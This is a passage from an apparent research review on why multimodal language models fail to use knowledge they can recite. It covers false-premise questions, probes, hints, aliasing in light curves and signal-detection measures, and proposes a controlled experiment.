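| Qwen3-Omni (open) | 40.6% | 72.8% | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 53.8% | 48.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94% of the false visual premises but answered only half of the ordinary visual questions correctly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it chose the rejection options too often. A test that contained only false premises would not have revealed this problem.

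The other seven models have the opposite problem, and obedience doesn't obviously explain it. "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" was one of the listed answers, so a model could reject the premise and still do what the user asked.

Asking directly did not bring out much hidden knowledge either. When asked whether the visual description was true or false, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 95.4% of the true descriptions but rejected only 5.8% of the false ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it rejected 92.2% of the false descriptions but accepted only 17.6% of the true ones. Asking for an explanation had mostly switched its usual answer from "true" to "false". If the test had included only false descriptions, the 92.2% could have looked like proof that the model already knew they were false. With true and false descriptions weighted equally, the eight open models scored between 50%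 and 61% on the plain true-or-false question, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the models' internal activity contains

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the open models detect false premises internally but fail to act on them. They trained linear probes to distinguish true premises from false ones based on a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The clip is the same whether the premise is true or false, so a successful probe might be picking up the result of the model's comparison between the question and the clip.

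A language model had written the questions, and its false details were somewhat predictable from the wording. A classifier that saw only the words of the question correctly judged 73.4% of the visual premises and 71.4% of the audio ones. The researchers therefore removed whatever they could predict from the wording and retrained the probes. For seven of the eight models, the new probes correctly judged about 77% to 81% of the visual premises and 65% to 70% of the audio ones. The visual probes beat the text-only classifier by 3 to 7 points, but the audio probes did worse than the classifier.

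Probes on the remaining model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, were almost 100% accurate at its second layer. The clip alone can't explain this, since it is the same for true and false premises. The model also rejects only 14% of false visual premises, so it is hard to believe that it compares the question with the clip almost perfectly by its second layer. The probes probably picked up some artefact.

To test whether the probes' information was useful, Nguyen and colleagues raised the scores of the two rejection options whenever a probe indicated that a premise was probably false. Averaged over the eight models, rejection of false premises rose from 11% to 54%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 65% to 52%. In a more cautious version that limited each model's loss on ordinary questions to 3 points, rejection rose to 29%.

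In the first result, the average of the two accuracies rose from 38% to 53%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that rejected every premise, choosing the visual or audio option to suit the question, would have scored 50%. The cautious version is better evidence, because the models improved without losing much elsewhere. Even in that version, the probes for seven of the models were right only 70% to 72% of the time, about as often as the classifier given only the wording, so the correction may have worked partly by using the same clues.

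### Why readable information may go unused

Even a perfect probe would not prove that a model knew a premise was false in any sense that affected its behaviour. Researchers train a probe with the right answers, so it can learn to find a pattern that the rest of the model may not use. *Senses Wide Shut* acknowledges that its probes might be responding to how plausible a premise is in general rather than to the detail that contradicts the film.

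*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how models judge hazards on building sites, draws the same distinction and tests separately whether the model uses the information, by intervening in the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one such intervention, in which researchers remove the pattern that a probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model was not relying on the pattern. Lietzow and colleagues similarly disabled attention heads and found that the models' answers about recoloured objects changed. Nguyen and colleagues added a signal instead, so their experiment shows that the information could help a model, but not that the model was already using it.

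If the models recognised false premises but answered the questions as posed anyway, rejection should often have been their second choice. In the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the correct rejection option came second for 23.0% of the false premises and 15.2% of the matching true ones, compared with 16.7% by chance. So a false premise slightly affects how these models rank the options, but not enough to suggest that they were close to rejecting it.

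Probes may be even less informative about conflicts between the image and the model's stored knowledge, the kind that most resembles a physical effect. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect, word by word, when a model's reasoning relied on contradictory information. It missed 67% of the words involved in image-knowledge conflicts, a higher share than for other conflicts. The researchers took their labels from what the models wrote, so the probe was not designed to find conflicts that a model noticed but didn't mention.

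Other evidence suggests models often fail to check the image at all. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false statement at the start of a model's own reasoning, for example that a black cap was red. They tested ten open models on questions about everyday photographs that the models could otherwise answer. The models answered correctly 50% of the time after the false statement, compared with 94% after a sentence that made no claim. When models accepted the false statement, they almost never questioned it in their reasoning, although their attention still went to the right object.

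No user had made the false claim, so these models were not deferring to one. When Lyu and colleagues put the same sentence in the user's prompt, some models resisted it better and others worse, which suggests that deferring to users and trusting their own reasoning are separate tendencies. Replacing the photograph with a written description raised the share of correct answers to 86%. That favours the second explanation, because a model that simply did not mention what it noticed should have done the same with the description.

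### From a false premise to an unmentioned effect

When a question contains a false premise, the wording shows what to check. If it mentions a blue shirt, the model only has to find the shirt and look at its colour. A question about a light curve contains no such cue to check the sampling, so aliasing should be harder to notice, and models that miss false premises are unlikely to do better with it. However, pressure to comply should matter less for physical effects, because a model doesn't have to contradict the user to mention sparse sampling, as it does to report a false premise.

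Shin's second finding is a closer match, since it is part of the data and the user hasn't mentioned it. But a report on the nodule can be correct without mentioning that finding, whereas aliasing changes the answer. A model that realised sparse sampling had turned a short, regular cycle into scatter would choose RR Lyrae, even if it answered only the question posed. With the physical prompt, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose that label for none of the 30 stars. The test asked for the label, so the models can hardly have worked out the right one and withheld it.

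The quasar example fits this explanation poorly for the same reason. The model was free to answer "no" when asked whether the spectrum contained both lines, and the prompt included a warning that redshift might have moved them out of range.

The wording of the light-curve test may still have narrowed what the models considered. They had to choose one of five labels, and the test described the physics of each class but not how a survey would record it. But a model that never considered the survey's schedule failed to notice its effect, rather than noticing it and leaving it out of the answer.

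This explanation is more plausible when the literal question can be answered without considering the effect. If a user asks for the period of a star measured every three days, a model might report 6.6 days without adding that a period of 0.55 days would produce the same points. A researcher could test whether the model knew this by adding an answer field for doubts about the data, and could include some well-sampled stars to count needless warnings.

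## Fourth explanation: reciting a fact is not the same as being able to use it

The other explanations assume that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. A sceptic could reject that assumption. Training text contains many explanations of aliasing, so a model that produces another has shown only that it can reproduce their wording, not that it can work out how aliasing would affect a particular star's light curve. If the sceptic is right, the models in the light-curve test never had the knowledge they seemed not to use, and asking for a definition is too easy a check. Education researchers distinguish parroting from inert knowledge, which a pupil has but does not apply, and on this view the models are parroting.

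### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely misunderstanding, and the paper calls such a set of questions a keystone.

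To define it exactly, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set *S* for which the following holds:

if *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, so it can agree with *f\** on all of *S* and still be wrong elsewhere. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In the main example, GPT-4o correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme scheme works, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then apparently recognised that they didn't.

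The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Published rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
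| Generate | Construct a game in which a certain player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that a rate of 1 would mean no better than chance, since guessing gets half the answers right. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates to undo this, which makes the errors in generating and editing look half as common as they were.

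The post's main objection, which is stronger, is that students memorise definitions too, and that many people who can define a dominant strategy would fail to construct a game that has one. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. They did try a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found only modest improvement. But success meant answering all ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that for only 35% of concepts (0.9 to the tenth power).

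In another test, they asked each model to write an example or a counterexample of a concept, and then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, did so in about 2%. The researchers take the contradictions as a sign of incoherent concepts. But each contradiction means that the model applied the concept correctly in exactly one of its two responses. Luck could explain some of these correct responses, but so could knowledge that the model retrieves only some of the time.

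*CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar split for recent Chinese coinages. Models that could describe what a new word meant often failed to restore the expression it came from, and mostly gave a synonym or an explanation instead. The researchers point out that training text usually contains such words with nothing linking them to their source. If so, the models may not have known where a word came from, and a correct description of its meaning would be little evidence that they did.

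### Examples that displace a formula

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* describes an experiment in which models stopped recalling formulas after seeing them in use. This should not happen to a model with a firm grasp of a formula. The experiment used 60 problems from five subjects. Each problem gives some measurements, and the model has to recall the law that connects them.

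One problem concerns a cooling object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cools from 90 °C to 70 °C in ten minutes and to 55 °C in another ten. When will it reach 30 °C? By Newton's law of cooling, the difference between the object and its surroundings shrinks by the same factor in each interval. The drops of 20 and 15 degrees give a factor of 0.75. The surroundings must then be at 10 °C, which makes the differences 80, 60 and 45 degrees. The model has to solve

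30 = 10 + 80 × 0.75^(t/10)

and the answer is about 48 minutes.

The researchers gave GPT-5.2 each problem 50 times with no examples and 50 times with ten. Each example was another set of measurements with the right answer, calculated from the same formula. GPT-4o then sorted the written solutions by whether they derived the answer from a law, fitted a pattern to numbers, or mixed the two.

| | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Derived from a law, no examples | Derived from a law, ten examples |
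|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

In every subject, examples made the model less likely to use a law, whether or not its accuracy fell. In one economics problem, GPT-5.2 had to work out how much buyers gain in a market with two competing firms. Without examples, it derived the correct figure, 1481.5. With examples, it derived the quantity sold, but then estimated the gain by drawing a line between two of the examples and got 1544.8. Economics scores also fell by 6 to 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

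The switch to pattern-fitting explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Among the economics answers that still used the law throughout, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%. If it had stayed at 88.3%, overall accuracy in economics would have fallen by about 8 points instead of 16.

The gains in geoscience came from examples that clarified the question, not from better scientific reasoning. One problem asked how long a particle would take to settle after a shift in depth. Without examples, GPT-5.2 subtracted the shift, while the answer key added it. The examples made clear that the shift should be added, and accuracy on that problem rose from 26% to 100%.

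The researchers then tried four ways to get the model to use the law again. They named the formula in the prompt, told the model not to fit a pattern, asked it to check its answer from first principles, or had it state the formula before giving it the examples.

| Correct answers | Ten examples only | Formula named | Told not to fit a pattern | Asked to check | Stated formula first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
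| Economics | 72.7% | 67.9% | 69.2% | 62.9% | 75.4% |
| Chemistry | 59.8% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 63.3% |
| Physics | 85.2% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Biology | 72.5% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% |
| Geoscience | 68.7% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Naming the formula lowered accuracy further in every subject but geoscience. If the examples had merely blocked retrieval, naming it should have undone much of the damage. Stating the formula first did best, but still left economics 13 points below its score without examples. Examples with full derivations didn't solve the problem either, unless they derived the answer to the same question the model was asked. When they covered other questions in the same subject, accuracy in economics reached only 77.5%.

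This result gives a sceptic some support, since a model that is given the name of the formula has little left to retrieve. The evidence is weak, though, partly because biology scores fell by about 24 points under three quite different instructions. Something else about those runs, which had 20 attempts per problem, may have differed. Every version also kept the ten examples. Naming the formula without any examples would have tested more directly whether the model could use it.

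### Changing the vocabulary

The same researchers replaced the scientific terms in the problems with made-up ones and left the mathematics unchanged. Without examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 55–88%, depending on the subject, to 2.5–14%. In economics, it fell from 88.3% to 2.5%. Ten examples raised the scores to 22–40%. The researchers conclude that the model finds a law by recognising keywords rather than by reasoning from the structure of the problem.

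That conclusion is too strong, because the vocabulary carries information. Without the words "temperature" and "cooling", the problem above describes only a quantity that goes from 90 to 70 to 55. A quadratic curve passes through those three points exactly and never drops below 39, so a quantity that followed it would never reach 30. You can rule that curve out only if you know the numbers describe a cooling object. A physicist would be stuck too, though the researchers did not test the disguised problems on one. Their list of prompts also omits the disguised version, so it is hard to judge how much the new wording hid.

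The result fits the first explanation about as well as the fourth, because technical terms help a model retrieve what it knows and disguising the problem removes them. Under either explanation, the result is relevant to plots. The light-curve test named the stars but not the effect of the survey's schedule on their light curves, so for that step the models had about as much verbal help as in a disguised problem.

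### The right law and the wrong diagram

When answering questions about diagrams, models sometimes state the right law and then misapply it. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, tested models on more than 13,000 questions about handwriting, emoji, graphs, circuits and molecules. In the physics questions, many answers stated the relevant law correctly but failed at the next step. For instance, a model might cite Ohm's law and then mistake the form of the relationship in the graph. Under Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so current plotted against voltage gives a straight line for a fixed resistor, while current plotted against resistance gives a falling curve.

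But many of these failures began with a misread constant or an overlooked connection in the circuit, and Li, Kuang and colleagues mainly blame poor perception of symbols. Their mathematics questions are better evidence for the sceptic's view. Models often misjudged the shape of a curve but did better on harder questions about it, apparently because they could rely on general facts about logarithms or quadratics. A model may therefore write a fluent, correct solution while making little use of the graph.

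Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tried to test seeing and reasoning separately. They showed simulated videos that stop early to six models and asked whether a moving object would reach its goal. For example, a cone might roll towards a solid wall or one with a hole in it. Five further questions tested whether the model had identified the object, the goal and any hidden obstacle, and whether it could predict motion and judge spatial relations.

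Passing these checks made little difference to accuracy. GPT-4o was right about the outcome 56.3% of the time when it had passed both physics checks and 54.4% when it had failed at least one. Of the six models, OpenAI's o1 showed the largest difference, with 60.1% and 48.6%. Two of the small models were slightly less accurate when they had passed.

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet infer that models often reach right answers by shortcuts, but guessing would produce much the same results. The question has two possible answers, and none of the models scored far above 50%, so there was little real success for the checks to predict. The more informative figure is that GPT-4o got the outcome wrong in 44% of the cases where it had passed both physics checks. It knew the physics that the checks tested, or had guessed it, but could not reliably use it to work out the outcome.

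### Available for one question and not for another

Most people have to think when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", although they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that the puzzle takes thought because the information that solves it was available for some purposes, such as spelling the word, but became available for this one only when the person solved the puzzle.

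In another of their cases, Jack rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows her, he says at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. It would be wrong to say simply that he knows or doesn't know which apartment is hers. Elga and Rayo propose describing him with a table that lists, for each kind of question, the information he can use at once in answering it. A model's table might have "aliasing distorts a signal sampled too rarely" beside the question "What is aliasing?" and nothing useful beside "What type of star is this?"

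The philosophers are writing about people, though they mean their account to cover minds built quite differently from ours. On this account, the sceptic cannot infer from a model's failure on the plot that its textbook answer reflected no knowledge, just as we cannot infer from Jack's silence that he never learned his neighbour's name. Whether a model knows about aliasing depends on what the knowledge is for.

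The sceptic can fairly reply that if only the table's row for textbook questions is filled in, then "the model has the information" just means "the model answers textbook questions". Elga and Rayo recognise that a table could shrink to a list of separate habits, so they require the kinds of question to be broad enough for the table to describe behaviour systematically. The dispute therefore depends on how many different uses a model can make of a fact, which researchers can measure.

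Their account deliberately leaves open what mechanism produces the pattern. It doesn't require a stored copy of the fact, as long as the thinker can produce the fact promptly when needed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts this account with one based on how a thinker processes representations. The difference matters for the RR Lyrae stars, where a model had to draw a conclusion by combining the short period with the wide spacing of the measurements. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory for thinkers who do not automatically see everything that follows from what they believe.

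### What would separate failed retrieval from missing ability

A hint that tells the model to expect scatter should help whether the model already has this knowledge and needs a reminder or lacks it and needs to be told.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found this problem in stories about people who lack some piece of information. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted what the character would do in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong action. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues warn that this improvement does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that the remaining errors do not prove it was incapable.

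A better test is to state the fact, so that the model doesn't have to retrieve it, and then ask for something the statement does not contain. Any remaining errors should come from an inability to use the fact. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to written questions based on Korean culture tests and professional exams. The researchers listed the facts that each question required and had GPT-5.5 write harder questions that required the same facts. Some asked the model being tested to judge whether a case met the condition of a single rule. Others asked it to decide which of two or more competing rules governed the case. The table shows results on 30 sets of questions, with the same facts required throughout each set, before the researchers supplied any of those facts.

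| Correct answers | Single rule | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Across all 287 questions, supplying the facts raised accuracy on single-rule questions to between 83.3% and 100% in all but one of the eight models. On questions with competing rules, accuracy reached only 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts were related, such as which rule was the exception, then raised accuracy by 2.9 to 15.3 points. So most errors on the simpler questions came from missing or unretrieved facts, while a good part of the errors on the harder questions came from trouble using facts the models had been given.

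GPT-6.1 Sol did not have this problem on the matched questions, which is evidence against the problem being a permanent limit of language models. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-6.1 Sol, because another OpenAI model wrote the questions and their answers. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had got wrong, so the error rates don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

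The equivalent test for aliasing would be a new problem posed in words. For example, a star that pulses every 0.7 days completes 7.14 cycles between measurements taken 5 days apart, so it will seem to have a period of 35 days. A model that can work this out with unfamiliar numbers, and for tides as well as stars, can do more than recite a definition. If it still failed on the plot, one of the other explanations would have to account for the failure. GPT-5's high scores on the astronomy Olympiad's theory problems suggest that leading models would pass this test.

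In the light-curve test, after being told to expect scatter from RR Lyrae stars, GPT-5.2 also labelled most of the slow-pulsing Miras as RR Lyrae. This is the sceptic's best evidence from the test, because an understanding of aliasing should have prevented the mistake.

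## What a hint can and cannot show

In most of the evidence for unused knowledge, a model fails, receives a hint, and then succeeds. The four explanations differ on why the hint worked. It may have helped the model retrieve knowledge it already had, put into words what the model had not picked up from the image, prompted the model to report something it had already detected, or supplied reasoning that the model could not do.

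A single hint can do several of these things at once. Telling a model that sparse sampling makes an RR Lyrae star look like random scatter may remind it of aliasing or teach it about aliasing. The hint also describes what the right answer looks like and draws attention to one of the five classes, which narrows the options. It may just make the model more likely to answer "RR Lyrae" for any messy plot. A higher detection rate is consistent with all of these effects.

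### Hints from weak to strong

One way to tell them apart is to vary how much the hint gives away. The table starts with the hint that gives away the least.

| Hint | Example | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Check for measurement effects." | The model could recall aliasing, see that it applied and work out the result, but had not looked for it. |
| List of effects, one of them relevant | "Consider dust, aliasing, moonlight and detector faults." | The model could pick out the relevant effect and apply it. |
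| Name of the effect | "Consider aliasing." | The model knew how aliasing works and could apply it to this plot. |
| Mechanism | "Measurements taken days apart cannot follow a faster cycle." | The model could work out the appearance from the cause, which it may not have known before. |
| Appearance | "An RR Lyrae star will look like dense scatter." | The model could match a description to a plot. |

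When a model succeeds after a general warning, its success is the best evidence of stored knowledge, because the warning contains none of that knowledge. Success shows almost nothing about what the model knew if it comes only after the appearance has been described.

A detailed hint can help even when a model has little access to the relevant knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small text models to stop recalling 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that required those algorithms. One model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without a hint, 38.8% with a general hint and 72.5% with step-by-step instructions. The training may have hidden the knowledge rather than erased it, so the instructions may have worked partly as a reminder. But a programmer who had never heard of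 the algorithm could also follow them.

Weak hints have had modest effects on how well models answer questions about images. *CounterCount* (2026) tested how well models count features in altered pictures. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised the models' average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, while people scored about 97.5% with or without it. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested models on medical images of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers. Mentioning that an image might show a rare case raised most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 points, and lowered one model's by 6. If these models had failed only because nothing had prompted them to check for anything unusual, the warnings should have helped much more.

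The order in the table is also only a guide. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) reports the effect of hints on four models that had made inconsistent statements about an image. Pointing out that there was a conflict raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, more than naming the object and attribute concerned, which raised it by about 1 point. Doing both raised it by 7.5 to 9.4 points.

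The prompt without the hint needs to be written as carefully as the hint. Ren and colleagues' physical prompt described an RR Lyrae star as having a "sawtooth-like light curve", which is accurate, but a sparsely sampled plot doesn't show that shape. It described active galaxies as varying randomly, with no period. A model that took these descriptions literally would have classified the scattered RR Lyrae plots as active galaxies. So some of the improvement with the appearance prompt may have come from removing a misleading description rather than adding a useful one.

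### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

To find out whether a hint has helped, a researcher needs the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, and a way to combine them. The detection rate alone is not enough, because a hint could raise it just by making the model say "yes" more often.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, provides one. It assumes that each input gives the model some amount of evidence for an effect, and that the model reports the effect when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Inputs that show the effect tend to give more evidence than inputs that don't, but the two groups overlap. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread:

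d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a model can't tell the groups apart, its two rates are equal and d′ is 0. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) treats a d′ of 0.5 as weak, 1 as moderate and 2 as strong.

The position of the threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

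c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the model is reluctant to report the effect, and a negative c means that it reports the effect readily.

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 plots with an effect and 100 without, and tries two different hints. The numbers are invented.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
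| No hint | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 60% |
| Hint A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% |
| Hint B | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% |

For hint A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. For hint B, z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, the same as without a hint. Both hints doubled the detection rate, but only hint A made the model better at telling the plots apart. Hint B lowered its threshold for reporting the effect, so the model made 40 more detections and 40 more false alarms. A study that used only plots with the effect could not have distinguished the two hints.

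Real models can differ in this way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two text models that were about equally accurate (65% and 64%) in deciding when to use a software tool. One model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, often needlessly. In other models, the researchers moved the criterion by altering the models' internal activity, and then by training, with no significant change in sensitivity.

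In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models sports videos that stopped at the first sign of an accident, and others of safe but vigorous play. One prompt asked the models to describe the situation and its most critical elements. The other asked whether there was any danger, which amounts to a general warning. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

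| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked to describe | 64% | 28% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, asked about danger | 67% | 59% | 0.21 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, asked to describe | 59% | 13% | 1.35 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, asked about danger | 88% | 88% | 0.00 |

With the hint, Doubao stopped distinguishing accident clips from safe ones. Its detection rate on the accident clips is therefore not evidence that it already knew about the danger and needed only the right question. This holds even though some of its false alarms on the safe clips are defensible, since a ski run is somewhat dangerous even when nobody falls.

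*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) produced a similar shift without a hint, by adding a pattern associated with fear to a model's internal activity. The model's detection rate for unsafe buildings in earthquake photographs rose from 27.0% to 75.7%, while d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The published figures imply that false alarms rose from none to about 10 among the 28 other buildings.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in both groups, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports unequal spreads in every text model tested, so small changes in d′ may mean little. The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually add half a case to the count and one to the total, but the result then depends heavily on the correction.

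In the light-curve test, GPT-5.2's d′ for telling RR Lyrae stars from Miras was about 1.5 (1.83 − 0.35) with the appearance prompt, which is fairly good despite its many mistakes. With the physical prompt, its detection rate was zero. The model could have been unable to recognise the class or just biased against using its name, so the zero rate can't show how much the hint improved its discrimination.

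### Controls for a convincing test

The first requirement is to test whether the same model knows about the same effect. This test should take place in a separate conversation, because asking about aliasing just before showing the plot would itself be a hint.

The test also needs inputs without the effect, which the study of requests with hidden flaws lacked. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) shows why. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 illusions, such as two equal lines that appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and a version of each with the cause of the illusion removed. For four of the figures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the illusion answer at least 90% of the time even when the cause was removed. For example, they reported a triangle in a drawing whose parts no longer suggested one. They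 had apparently recognised the kind of figure and given the usual answer. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports that other models also usually answered that an illusion was present in images altered to break it.

Watanabe's study also varied the strength of the hints, at eight levels from a false statement to the truth. When asked which line *is* longer, the models gave the illusion answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and whether it could think first. They gave it much more often when asked which line *looks* longer, and telling them the illusion's name made no difference. Even after being told that the lines were equal, they gave it in 71% to 89% of cases. That answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the lines still look unequal to people who know the truth. But the results show that the wording of a question can matter more than the information in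 a hint.

A third control is a misleading hint, which tests how readily the model accepts what it is told. Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image probably showed unusual anatomy, gave them the answer this implied, and asked them to answer differently only if they saw direct evidence. The suggested answer was correct for unusual images and wrong for ordinary ones.

| | Unusual images: no hint → correct hint | Ordinary images: no hint → wrong hint | Average of the two |
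|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% → 95% | 80% → 42% | 62% → 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% → 82% | 81% → 43% | 60.5% → 62.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% → 50% | 67% → 57% | 54% → 53.5% |

The ordinary images show that GPT-5 mostly accepted the suggestion, although the picture still had some influence. It gave the suggested answer 95% of the time when that answer was right and at most 58% of the time when it was wrong. With only the unusual images, GPT-5's 51-point rise would have looked like strong evidence that it could see the anatomy once reminded.

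A hint can also mislead if it was written for a different image. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints that pointed to the relevant part of a photograph without revealing the answer. They compared these hints with a checklist of twelve common types of error, hints written for the wrong photograph, and a second attempt with no hint. Each cell in the table gives the share of the original errors that the vision-language model corrected, followed by the change in its overall accuracy.

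| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt, no hint | 6%, −1.0 | 8%, −0.4 | 16%, +0.6 |
| Checklist | 17%, −2.6 | 33%, +2.3 | 28%, +0.3 |
| Hint for another photograph | 21%, −3.4 | 12%, −1.5 | 30%, −0.3 |
| Hint for this photograph | 49%, +6.0 | 62%, +7.7 | 46%, +3.8 |

When given hints about the wrong photograph, GPT-5 Nano corrected 30% of its errors but changed enough correct answers to wrong ones that its accuracy fell slightly. Any study that gives hints only after failures and counts the successes that follow will credit the hint with some of these chance corrections. Up to 16% of the errors disappeared on a second attempt without any hint, so repeated runs are necessary.

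The researcher should also present the same content as text and as an image, to see whether the model fails because the content is in an image. Giving the model the question and the hint without the image tests whether the hint gives away the answer. When Hou and colleagues did this, accuracy was 24 to 44 points lower than with the photograph, so their hints did not simply contain the answers.

Finally, the examples should not be in the training data. In Watanabe's study, summaries of the Claude models' thinking included the name of the illusion and its typical answer, even though the drawings were new. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on their data, because the surveys are public.

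### A complete experiment on aliasing

A researcher could simulate 100 new RR Lyrae stars and 100 new active galaxies, each observed on two schedules. The sparse schedule would have one measurement every few days, and the dense schedule would have one every half hour for several nights, often enough to show a star's pulses clearly. The researcher would present every light curve as both a plot and a table, and an astronomer would confirm that the sparse light curves contain enough information to classify the objects.

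In separate conversations, the model would first explain aliasing, solve a new sampling problem in words, and estimate how far apart the measurements in a plot are. It would then classify each object under seven prompts: no hint, each of the five hints in the first table, and a false hint that active galaxies look like dense scatter. It would reason before choosing a label, then list any doubts about the data. Running everything ten times would give 400 × 2 × 7 × 10 = 56,000 answers, about an eighth as many as Watanabe collected.

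The table shows what each explanation predicts. Here d′ measures how well the model tells sparsely observed RR Lyrae stars from active galaxies.

| | Stored but not retrieved | Image does not connect | Noticed but left out | Recited but not usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains aliasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solves the new problem in words | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the spacing from the plot | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes |
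| Mentions sparse sampling without a hint | Rarely | More often with a table | Often | Rarely |
| d′ with a table instead of a plot | Slightly higher | Much higher | Little change | Little change |
| d′ with a plot and the word "aliasing" | Much higher | Little change | Higher | Little change |
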